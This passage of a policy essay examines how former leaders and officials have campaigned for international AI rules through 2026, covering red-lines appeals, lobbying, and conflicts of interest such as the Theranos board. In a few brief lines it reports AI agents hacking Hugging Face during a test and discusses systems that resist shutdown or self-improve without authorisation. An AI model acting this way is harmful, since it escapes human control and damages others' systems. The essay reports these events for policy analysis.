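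Nine of the more than 200 people who had signed at the launch were former heads of state or ministers, including Robinson, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. The organisers still put former heads of state first in the title of their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The news site Semafor omitted "former" from its headline, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), although the heads of state on the list had all left office. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and knows far more about AI than Letta does, but the former leaders gave editors a different story by making the letter look like politics instead of another warning from scientists.

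Semafor compared the long series of appeals on AI to "experts screaming into the void" and thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to enact red lines.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats, but their website gives examples. Governments could forbid anyone to give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They could also ban systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. Some of these bans would be harder to apply than others. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but people could disagree about whether a company that uses one model to write the training code for the next has let AI "significantly" improve itself.

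The organisers' suggested steps were also too slow to meet the signatories' deadline. The signatories wanted an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, but the last suggested step, for the same date, was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them.

Within six months the campaign had held six workshops in five countries and had been in touch with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers see this as convergence, though it is agreement on a list of worries among people who had accepted an invitation to discuss them. The hard part is deciding where to draw each line and who may inspect.

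A month after the launch, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which uses the term for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably.

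Among the signatories, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop highlighted Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Robinson also signed, as did Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on Obama's National Security Council; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; and seven former members of Congress from both parties. By the Future of Life Institute's count, nearly 65,000 people eventually joined them.

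Bannon and Rice agree on very little, so neither is likely to have signed as a favour to the other, and their signatures are more informative together than those of two allies would be. They are not independent judges of the technology, because neither is an expert and both presumably relied on the same scientists. Their signatures do show that in late 2025 a person in either American party could hold this view.

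Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense. He said it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. In a poll the institute also published, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

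The statement is about thirty words long, which helps to explain how Rice and Bannon could both sign it and why a government would struggle to use it. The signatories did not propose who should decide when scientists had reached a consensus, or how to tell a project that aims at superintelligence from one that is only building the next model. They did not address a particular government or give a date.

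### From present harms to existential threats

On 27 March 2026 five members of The Elders published a declaration with eleven scientists, scholars and public figures. The five were Robinson, Brundtland, Helen Clark, the former Mongolian president Elbegdorj Tsakhia, and Santos, who now chaired the group. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) calls for urgent action in three areas. The first is peace and security, where the signatories said that armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely. The second is the rule of law and human rights, including mass surveillance and discrimination. The third is the environment, because data centres use so much electricity and water.

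The March declaration does not use the words "existential" or "superintelligence", or warn that people might lose control of AI. The signatories went no further than saying that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". They also wanted "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects.

The co-signatories' differing concerns probably explain part of this. Bengio and Russell worry mainly about losing control of advanced systems, while Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman are best known for studying what AI is already doing to workers, civilians and the environment, and a joint text has to suit all of them. Recent events probably contributed too, since Anthropic had refused early in the year to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American military.

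The declaration's main institutional request was for a more inclusive global dialogue on governing AI. The UN had already scheduled one for July.

In the same month as that dialogue, Santos and another member, the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, attended an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican and signed a declaration that went much further on the pace of AI development. *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026) asks governments, companies and international organisations to make possible a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable models of the day, supported by verification and outside evaluation. It also says that no government should permit fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, unless people can monitor the process and stop it.

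Robinson returned to existential risk on 17 September, in a TIME article written with Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Both had signed the red lines call. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

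Both of their examples were in trouble that week. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February, and governments still could not sign the Pandemic Agreement. Üzümcü's field, chemical disarmament, is a better precedent. The red lines campaign points out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors can check a chemical stockpile by weighing drums of nerve agent, and nobody has an equivalent procedure for an AI model that someone has copied to another computer.

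Four days later the full group published its principles for leaders. The Elders opened with "the existential and other threats posed by artificial intelligence", and under the first principle, humanity, they wrote that AI must never control humans. They kept the March themes, asking leaders to reject weapons that select their own targets (under restraint) and to break up concentrated power (under accountability). The preamble, however, no longer mentions the environment, which had been one of three urgent areas in March.

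The Elders called AI an existential threat in each of the three statements they issued alone, in 2023, September 2024 and September 2026. The softer language appears in the texts they wrote with partners, so the difference in wording does not seem to reflect a change of mind. The summer's security incidents may also have made the older warning easier to repeat.

The Elders wrote that the goal of international cooperation on AI is "not to slow progress" but to make it safe, trustworthy and beneficial. Robinson had already signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Santos had asked for a slowdown about ten weeks earlier. The three positions can be reconciled, but only barely. The Future of Life Institute also said that it didn't want to slow AI in general, only to steer it towards controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. On that reading, banning superintelligence would not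 slow progress in general. In practice, a ban would stop some of the work the leading companies most want to do, because they are trying to build more general systems.

The timing of the disclaimer was also odd. In the weeks before, the heads of several of the largest AI companies had said that development should slow down. The Elders told leaders to listen to companies that were "crying out for stronger governance", but asked for less than some of those companies' chief executives had.

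| Text | Who should act | What it asks about the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders, 2023 | Any country willing to go to the General Assembly | Nothing |
| Letter with the Future of Life Institute, February 2024 | All world leaders | Nothing |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments, by the end of 2026 | Bans on particular uses and behaviours |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | A prohibition until two conditions are met |
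| The Elders and experts, March 2026 | Governments worldwide | A change of direction, not of speed |
| Vatican declaration, July 2026 | Governments, companies and international organisations | A coordinated slowdown |
| The Elders' principles, September 2026 | The United States and China first | No slowing of progress |

### The United Nations week of September 2026

The Elders published their principles on the opening Monday of the General Assembly's busiest week, when many other announcements were competing for attention. That day the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) says the immediate cause was an incident over the summer in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test run by OpenAI. Before that, in June, the panel had said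 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" by itself or through malicious users, according to the United Nations.

Also on Monday, 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both Finland's president and its prime minister signing. Aguirre counts 22 countries, apparently by counting signatures. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries supported it by the next day.

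The signatories asked companies to test their models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

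News reports made the statement sound stricter than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders urged binding safety measures. The signatories did call for mandatory testing, but did not say what law would make it mandatory. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) used a summary from the news agency NTB, in which the new institution would summon states that cross agreed limits. In the original, the institution would call a meeting when an AI system becomes capable enough, even if no state had done anything wrong.

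The two founders of the call differed slightly on speed. Alexander Stubb said that people could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred cooperation. Jonas Gahr Støre said that work on the most advanced models must go only as fast as people can keep control of it. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the country's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he more or less conceded that it would change little, saying that a country like Norway has to use whatever diplomatic means it has when a few companies in a few countries control the research.

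On Tuesday, António Guterres, in his last address to world leaders as secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. He also welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported. Emmanuel Macron, whose country was not on the original list, joined Stubb in pressing for stronger controls. Donald Trump then rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

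On Wednesday three chief executives briefed the Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that the AI agents had hacked. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests are close to the first two in the serving leaders' call.

Trump's refusal ruled out the kind of institution that Finland and Norway had in mind, at least with American membership. Part of what The Elders wanted was still possible, because they had asked the United States and China to start the negotiations, and the two governments were holding official talks on AI that same month. Aguirre suggested that each country instead require licences for powerful systems, make companies liable for harm, halt the most dangerous research and bar from its market any company that cannot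 meet basic safety requirements. A country of five million people cannot do much with such a rule alone, but the European Union could, and neither needs Trump's permission to adopt one.

### Where the serving leaders' call came from

The Elders had been asking for international rules on AI since 2023, so the timing test does not exclude them. It does exclude the TIME article as the origin of the call, because Støre was already talking to foreign colleagues about AI by 16 September, the day before the article appeared. But the Elders' appeal had been public for three years, so it cannot by itself explain why these leaders acted that month.

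The most visible channel is through Kenya. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, signed the March declaration, and President William Ruto signed the September call. Thigo wrote on social media that he was "privileged and humbled" to sign, according to KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*. The Kenyan press treated the declaration as national news, and Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026) shows Thigo with Santos.

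Thigo resembles Georgi Arbatov and Marietje Schaake, the serving insiders who took their commissions' ideas home. Schaake, now at Stanford, signed the March declaration too. But as a serving envoy, Thigo could also have carried Kenya's views to the former leaders, and Kenya was interested in the subject well before March. It had joined an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Thigo had sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. There is no public record of Thigo taking the declaration to Ruto or advising him on the September call.

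Brundtland is a more promising link, because Støre helped start the call and Ruto only signed it. Støre belongs to Brundtland's party, worked in her office when she was prime minister of Norway, and was her chief of staff at the World Health Organization. She signed The Elders' statement of 2023, the letter of 2024 and the declaration of March 2026. He would certainly have taken a phone call from her, but neither has said that she phoned him.

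Crawford and Robinson each have a weaker link to a prime minister who signed in September. Crawford sits on the AI council of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and Robinson's successors in Irish politics include the taoiseach, Micheál Martin.

A rough comparison suggests that these connections explain little. Of the five members of The Elders who signed in March, two come from countries on the September list (Norway and Ireland). The other three, Santos, Clark and Elbegdorj, come from Colombia, New Zealand and Mongolia, which are not on it. Most of the 20 countries on the list, including Finland, Estonia, Singapore and Kazakhstan, had nobody among the sixteen people who signed in March. Eleven of the 20 are in Europe, not counting Turkey, as one would expect if Stubb and Støre had first called the colleagues they knew best.

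The leaders did not mention former officials when they explained their reasons. The text of the call cited AI systems that had broken into real computer systems, and warnings from "leading scientists and executives". The Office of the President of Finland added that the heads of the largest American AI companies had raised the alarm about their own firms in recent weeks, and that Guterres regarded uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had asked for international red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A press release would not mention a private conversation with Brundtland, but the public reasons are enough to explain the call and fit its date.

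It is harder to say how much the companies' warnings added to the effect of the incidents, since the executives were partly reacting to the same events. Støre's remark about heads of arms companies suggests that the executives' warnings carried special weight with him. NRK linked its report to an earlier article in which Norwegian sceptics argued that doomsday prophecies benefit the AI companies.

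Comparing wording is another way to test for influence, and it worked for the public core of the internet. In 2023 The Elders asked for an agency to manage AI, modelled on the atomic energy agency, and the serving leaders wanted to explore an institution with some of the same functions. But the leaders of OpenAI had suggested an atomic energy agency for AI in May 2023, and Kissinger and many others took up the comparison, so the idea can't be traced to The Elders. The serving leaders did not use the phrase "red lines" in their call. They referred instead to capability thresholds, which resemble the risk thresholds that companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to set for their own models.

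So the call would very probably have appeared in much the same form without The Elders. Their work on AI has reached level 1, and it may yet do more in some areas. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence* describes a programme that includes support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September The Elders co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and the Future of Life Institute, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin at a conference in November. A proposal with a negotiating forum, a date and government sponsors is closer to what worked for the cyberspace commission than anything in the principles is.

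### Red lines in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no international agreement on red lines for AI, and governments are not negotiating one of the kind the signatories wanted. The campaign had identified opportunities at an AI summit in India in February, the Geneva dialogue in July and the General Assembly in September, and all three have passed. The UN dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027. The last opportunity on the campaign's list, France's presidency of the G7, ends on 31 December.

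The campaign points to some narrower limits that predate it. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses outright, but only within the EU. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is not limited to one region. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons comes closest to a red line between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, but it has no means of enforcement.

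The latest signed text began with King Charles III, who, like retired statespeople, has no executive power. In September he invited leading people from the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland. On 4 December, 27 days before the red lines deadline, and after further confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published the resulting principles in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presents them as a way to head off "existential risks". They are a voluntary framework for developing and using AI, and they commit no government to anything.

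## Conflicts of interest and partisanship among former officials

George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn had authority on nuclear weapons because they had dealt with them for decades. All four also sat on the board of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose machine did not do what its founder claimed. Anyone who wants to dismiss a former official's warning about AI can cite Theranos, or ask who is paying the official and which political party benefits from the warning.

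### The Theranos board

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Shultz met her in July 2011 and joined the board soon afterwards. Over the next three years he introduced her to most of the other outside directors, including Kissinger, Perry and Nunn. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, tells the story in *Bad Blood* (2018).

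Theranos's machine could do only about a dozen kinds of test. The company ran most of the others on commercial analysers, some of which it had altered, and hid this from its partners and investors. It also seems to have misled its directors. James Mattis, a retired general on the board, testified in 2021 that he had not known the company was using other firms' machines. Shultz said in a deposition that it had not occurred to him to look into this.

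Shultz had more reason than anyone else on the board to look into Theranos. His grandson Tyler worked there, found that its machines were failing quality checks, and told him so in 2014, but Shultz believed Holmes. The following year, when the company suspected Tyler of talking to Carreyrou, two of its lawyers were waiting for Tyler at his grandfather's house. Shultz later praised his grandson for putting the truth and patients' safety first.

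The other three were no more sceptical in public. Perry, who has a doctorate in mathematics and once ran an electronics company, told *The New Yorker* in 2014 that Holmes had a social conscience Steve Jobs had lacked. Kissinger wrote in a tribute to her for *TIME* in April 2015 that "others will judge the technical aspects of Theranos". But the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis had pointed out in a medical journal two months earlier that Theranos had published almost no data for others to judge.

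After Carreyrou's first article in October 2015, Theranos moved the four to an advisory board, which it dissolved in January 2017. In 2016 the company cancelled two years of results from its machine. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

The four could not have removed Holmes, because she held almost all the votes, but they could have asked questions or resigned. Instead, their reputations helped her. Reporters described the board as one of the most distinguished in American business, and an investor could easily assume that such people had checked the technology. But the others had largely relied on Shultz, and Shultz had relied on Holmes, so the support of all four rested on little more than his impression of her.

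Former officials need not keep quiet about technologies they didn't work on. Theranos also fooled Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, and investors with much more money at stake. Vouching for a company's secret machine is different from repeating a warning that many independent scientists have already made in public. A former minister who says that AI could be dangerous passes on a judgment that anyone can trace to researchers and dispute. But the former minister adds no evidence, and the risk of repeating the Theranos mistake grows when all the briefings come from one company or one friend.

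### Paid work and the rules on it

The Elders' principle that leaders must not depend on the industry they govern applies to people in office. Several former British leaders have gone to work for technology companies or run organisations that depend on their owners' money:

| Former official | Paid role or funding | Official restrictions | Public position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, prime minister 2022–2024 | Senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, from October 2025 | No lobbying of the British government until July 2026 | Said in 2023 that Britain should not rush to regulate, but also that companies should not mark their own homework |
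| George Osborne, chancellor 2010–2016 | Managing director at OpenAI, from January 2026 | None | Urges countries to adopt AI faster |
| Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister 2010–2015 | Executive at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2025 | None | Said in 2023 that the hype about AI had run ahead of the technology |
| Tony Blair, prime minister 1997–2007 | His institute has received gifts or pledges of at least £257 million since 2021 from Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle | None | Wants governments to adopt AI quickly; called in 2023 for a national laboratory to test its safety |

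Only Sunak had to seek official advice before starting, because British ministers must do so before taking a job within two years of leaving office. Until October 2025 they applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which could recommend a delay or attach conditions but couldn't punish anyone who ignored its advice.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post shows that the committee considered Sunak's decisions as prime minister and the information and influence he could offer. It reviewed the Microsoft post in a matching *Advice Letter* (2025). Hersey (2025) reports in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* that the committee worried he could give the companies an unfair advantage, particularly while technology companies were trying to influence AI regulation.

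Sunak was to provide "high-level strategic perspectives" on economic and geopolitical trends and not lobby for two years, PYMNTS reported. The ban ran from his departure as prime minister in July 2024, so it had only about nine months left. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. Unlike Osborne, Clegg and Blair, he is still a member of Parliament and must declare outside earnings in a public register.

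The government closed ACOBA the same month. The prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission deals with former officials. The commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026), for example, concerns a former civil servant who was joining the advisory board of UKAI, a trade body for AI companies. Potter and UKAI both promised to respect his lobbying ban, and the commission told him that complying was his personal responsibility.

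American rules have more force, since breaking them is a crime. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they handled personally. For two years after leaving office, cabinet secretaries may not lobby their old department or the most senior officials elsewhere in the executive branch. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members for one. The law doesn't cover former presidents, and it lets any former official advise a company behind the scenes as soon as they leave office.

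Both countries' rules deal mainly with private access to former colleagues. They don't stop a former minister from publishing an article on AI regulation the day after an AI company hires him, or require him to disclose the job. The restrictions also expire long before most elder statespeople take up a cause. Clegg joined Facebook more than three years after he left the government, and Osborne joined OpenAI after nine and a half.

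### What the money changes

Timing helps show whether money shaped a former official's views, just as it helps show whether the official influenced a government. Sunak spoke against a rush to regulate in October 2023, two years before Microsoft or Anthropic hired him, so their pay can't have caused that view. Blair's institute has urged Britain to connect its public records so that AI can use them. Ellison recommends the same, which would suit his company because it sells databases. But Blair was already trying to introduce a national identity card and register as prime minister.

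Clegg is harder to judge. In 2016, before he joined Facebook, he wrote that he found its culture grating, but as an executive he became its main public defender. After leaving Meta in 2025, he still took the industry's side in a copyright dispute, saying that a British rule requiring artists' permission would kill the country's AI industry overnight. He may have come to believe the industry's position, or he may have been defending it out of habit.

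Funding probably affects which former officials the public hears more than it changes their minds. A company can look through dozens of retired ministers for one who already agrees with it, then pay for the minister's staff, travel and research. Sponsored officials may all be sincere, but an audience that hears mostly from them will get a distorted idea of what former officials think.

Readers can easily take Osborne's commercial interest into account. He argued in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) that countries making little use of AI risked falling behind, and published it on OpenAI's website under his job title. He oversees OpenAI for Countries, an overseas extension of the company's American data-centre programme, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former UK finance minister Osborne to lead global Stargate expansion* (2025). RTÉ reported that he and a colleague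 were pitching the programme to government officials the same month his article appeared. He may be right that countries should adopt AI faster, but in that job he would say so whether or not it was true. The interests behind the work of Blair's institute are harder to take into account, because it publishes policy research under its own name. The institute denies that its donors decide its advice.

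Funders of the campaigns for stricter rules have interests too. The Elders' backers have included the Dutch Postcode Lottery, foundations created with money from eBay, Peter Gabriel and Richard Branson, none of whom sells AI models. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement that Mary Robinson signed, got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 call for a pause in AI development. That year he also started an AI company, which was behind its rivals and could have benefited from a pause.

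### Stewart, Carson and the 2026 midterms

Two former members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded the non-profit Public First Action to campaign for AI safeguards. It does not have to disclose its donors. It works with three super PACs, committees that must disclose their donors and can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stewart leads the one that backs Republicans and Carson the one that backs Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

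By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In April, Anthropic was still its only disclosed donor (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections.

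For two months neither side mentioned that condition, and news organisations assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements. The news site Transformer, in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, argued that the confusion probably helped Stewart and Carson, because their group looked like a match for Leading the Future and politicians who favoured regulation could feel safer. Leading the Future is a rival network whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

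Anthropic's staff can give directly to the super PACs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May, which the committee could spend on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)). Five colleagues gave about $2.2 million more by the end of June. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also contributed, according to a report on Rep. Lieu's official website.

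Critics say that Anthropic wants policies that would help its business, and some of the policies it supports would. When it announced its second gift, Anthropic (2026) asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against "distillation", in which a competitor trains its model on the answers of a better one. Both would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But it also asked that governments be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's own. These powers might hurt smaller competitors more, since a large company can more easily afford the tests, but a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to invite the government to stop its next release. The case for export controls therefore needs independent support more than the case for mandatory testing does.

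Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws, both of which its donors' companies would want anyway.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

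AI super PACs spent much less in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had entered. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that four Democrats backed by Stewart and Carson's network won, while four of its Republicans lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main exception among its Republicans.

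The results are poor evidence for Carson's claim that "We showed our might," since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and would have won many of these races anyway. They are equally poor evidence that Republican voters punish candidates who favour AI safeguards. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network's support for Ricketts and for Rhett Marques, who lost in Alabama, went into their primaries, which both got through.

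### The letter from 51 intelligence officials

In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. On 19 October, 51 former intelligence officials, including several former heads of the CIA, published a letter saying that the release of the emails had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and that they had no evidence of Russian involvement.

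*Politico*'s headline omitted the officials' caveats and said they had called the story Russian disinformation. Three days later Biden also omitted them when he told a debate audience that 50 former national intelligence people had described the accusation as a Russian plant. But the laptop was real, and the FBI had held it since December 2019. Prosecutors used material from it at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

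In 2023 Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director who had organised the letter, told a congressional committee that a call about the story from Antony Blinken, then an adviser to Biden's campaign, had prompted it. Morell said he had wanted to warn the public about Russia and also to help Biden. Blinken said he had not asked for a letter. House Republicans spent the next two years investigating the signatories and reported that two of them had been CIA contractors at the time of the letter. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump ordered the revocation of any security clearances the signatories still held.

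The signatories had some grounds for suspicion, because Russia had stolen and leaked Democrats' emails in 2016. American intelligence agencies also concluded in 2021 that people linked to Russia had spread accusations against Biden during the campaign. Nothing in the letter was strictly false, but the officials asked readers to trust their experience instead of evidence, two weeks before an election, and did not disclose the campaign's part in the letter's origin. Since Trump's order, a former official who still needs a clearance for work also has a reason to avoid any warning that might annoy a future president.

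### Does a bipartisan list protect?

Many of the 51 had worked for presidents of both parties and said so in the letter, but this didn't help them because it was obvious who would benefit. Having signatories from both parties protects best against accusations of partisanship when the request doesn't favour either side. The four, two Republicans and two Democrats, met that standard in their 2007 articles by asking for something neither party had adopted, a year and ten months before an election.

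Public First is a harder case because it has leaders from both parties, but its spending, which is public, can make it look like a Democratic operation. By about the middle of 2026, the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. However, $13.2 million of the Democratic total went to Bores, and in all other races combined the network had spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. Opponents are likely to quote the overall totals, a risk Stewart and Carson took when they moved from issuing warnings to backing candidates. They may also have lost some trust by taking sides, as the retired officers in Michael Robinson's experiment did.

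Bipartisanship does not prevent financial conflicts of interest or ignorance of the technology. The Theranos board had former officials from both parties. The group that called for abolishing nuclear weapons was also bipartisan, and activists still attacked Shultz and Perry for their ties to companies that ran weapons laboratories.

### What an audience would need to know

To judge whether a former official resembles the paid messenger in the Bayes example, an audience needs to know who pays him, how much and since when, including shares and gifts to any institute or charity he runs. The date shows whether his opinion came before the money. The audience also needs to know what the payer wants from government, to see which of his proposals the payer would oppose.

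Some useful disclosures are unrelated to pay and take no more than a sentence. Morell could have written that a campaign adviser's call had prompted the letter. Public First could have announced the limits on Anthropic's gift in February. The four directors of Theranos could have said that they hadn't examined its machine.

Disclosure has limits. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. An audience is safer if someone without a stake can check the claim. Shultz could have asked Theranos to split a few hundred blood samples with a hospital laboratory and compare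 the results.
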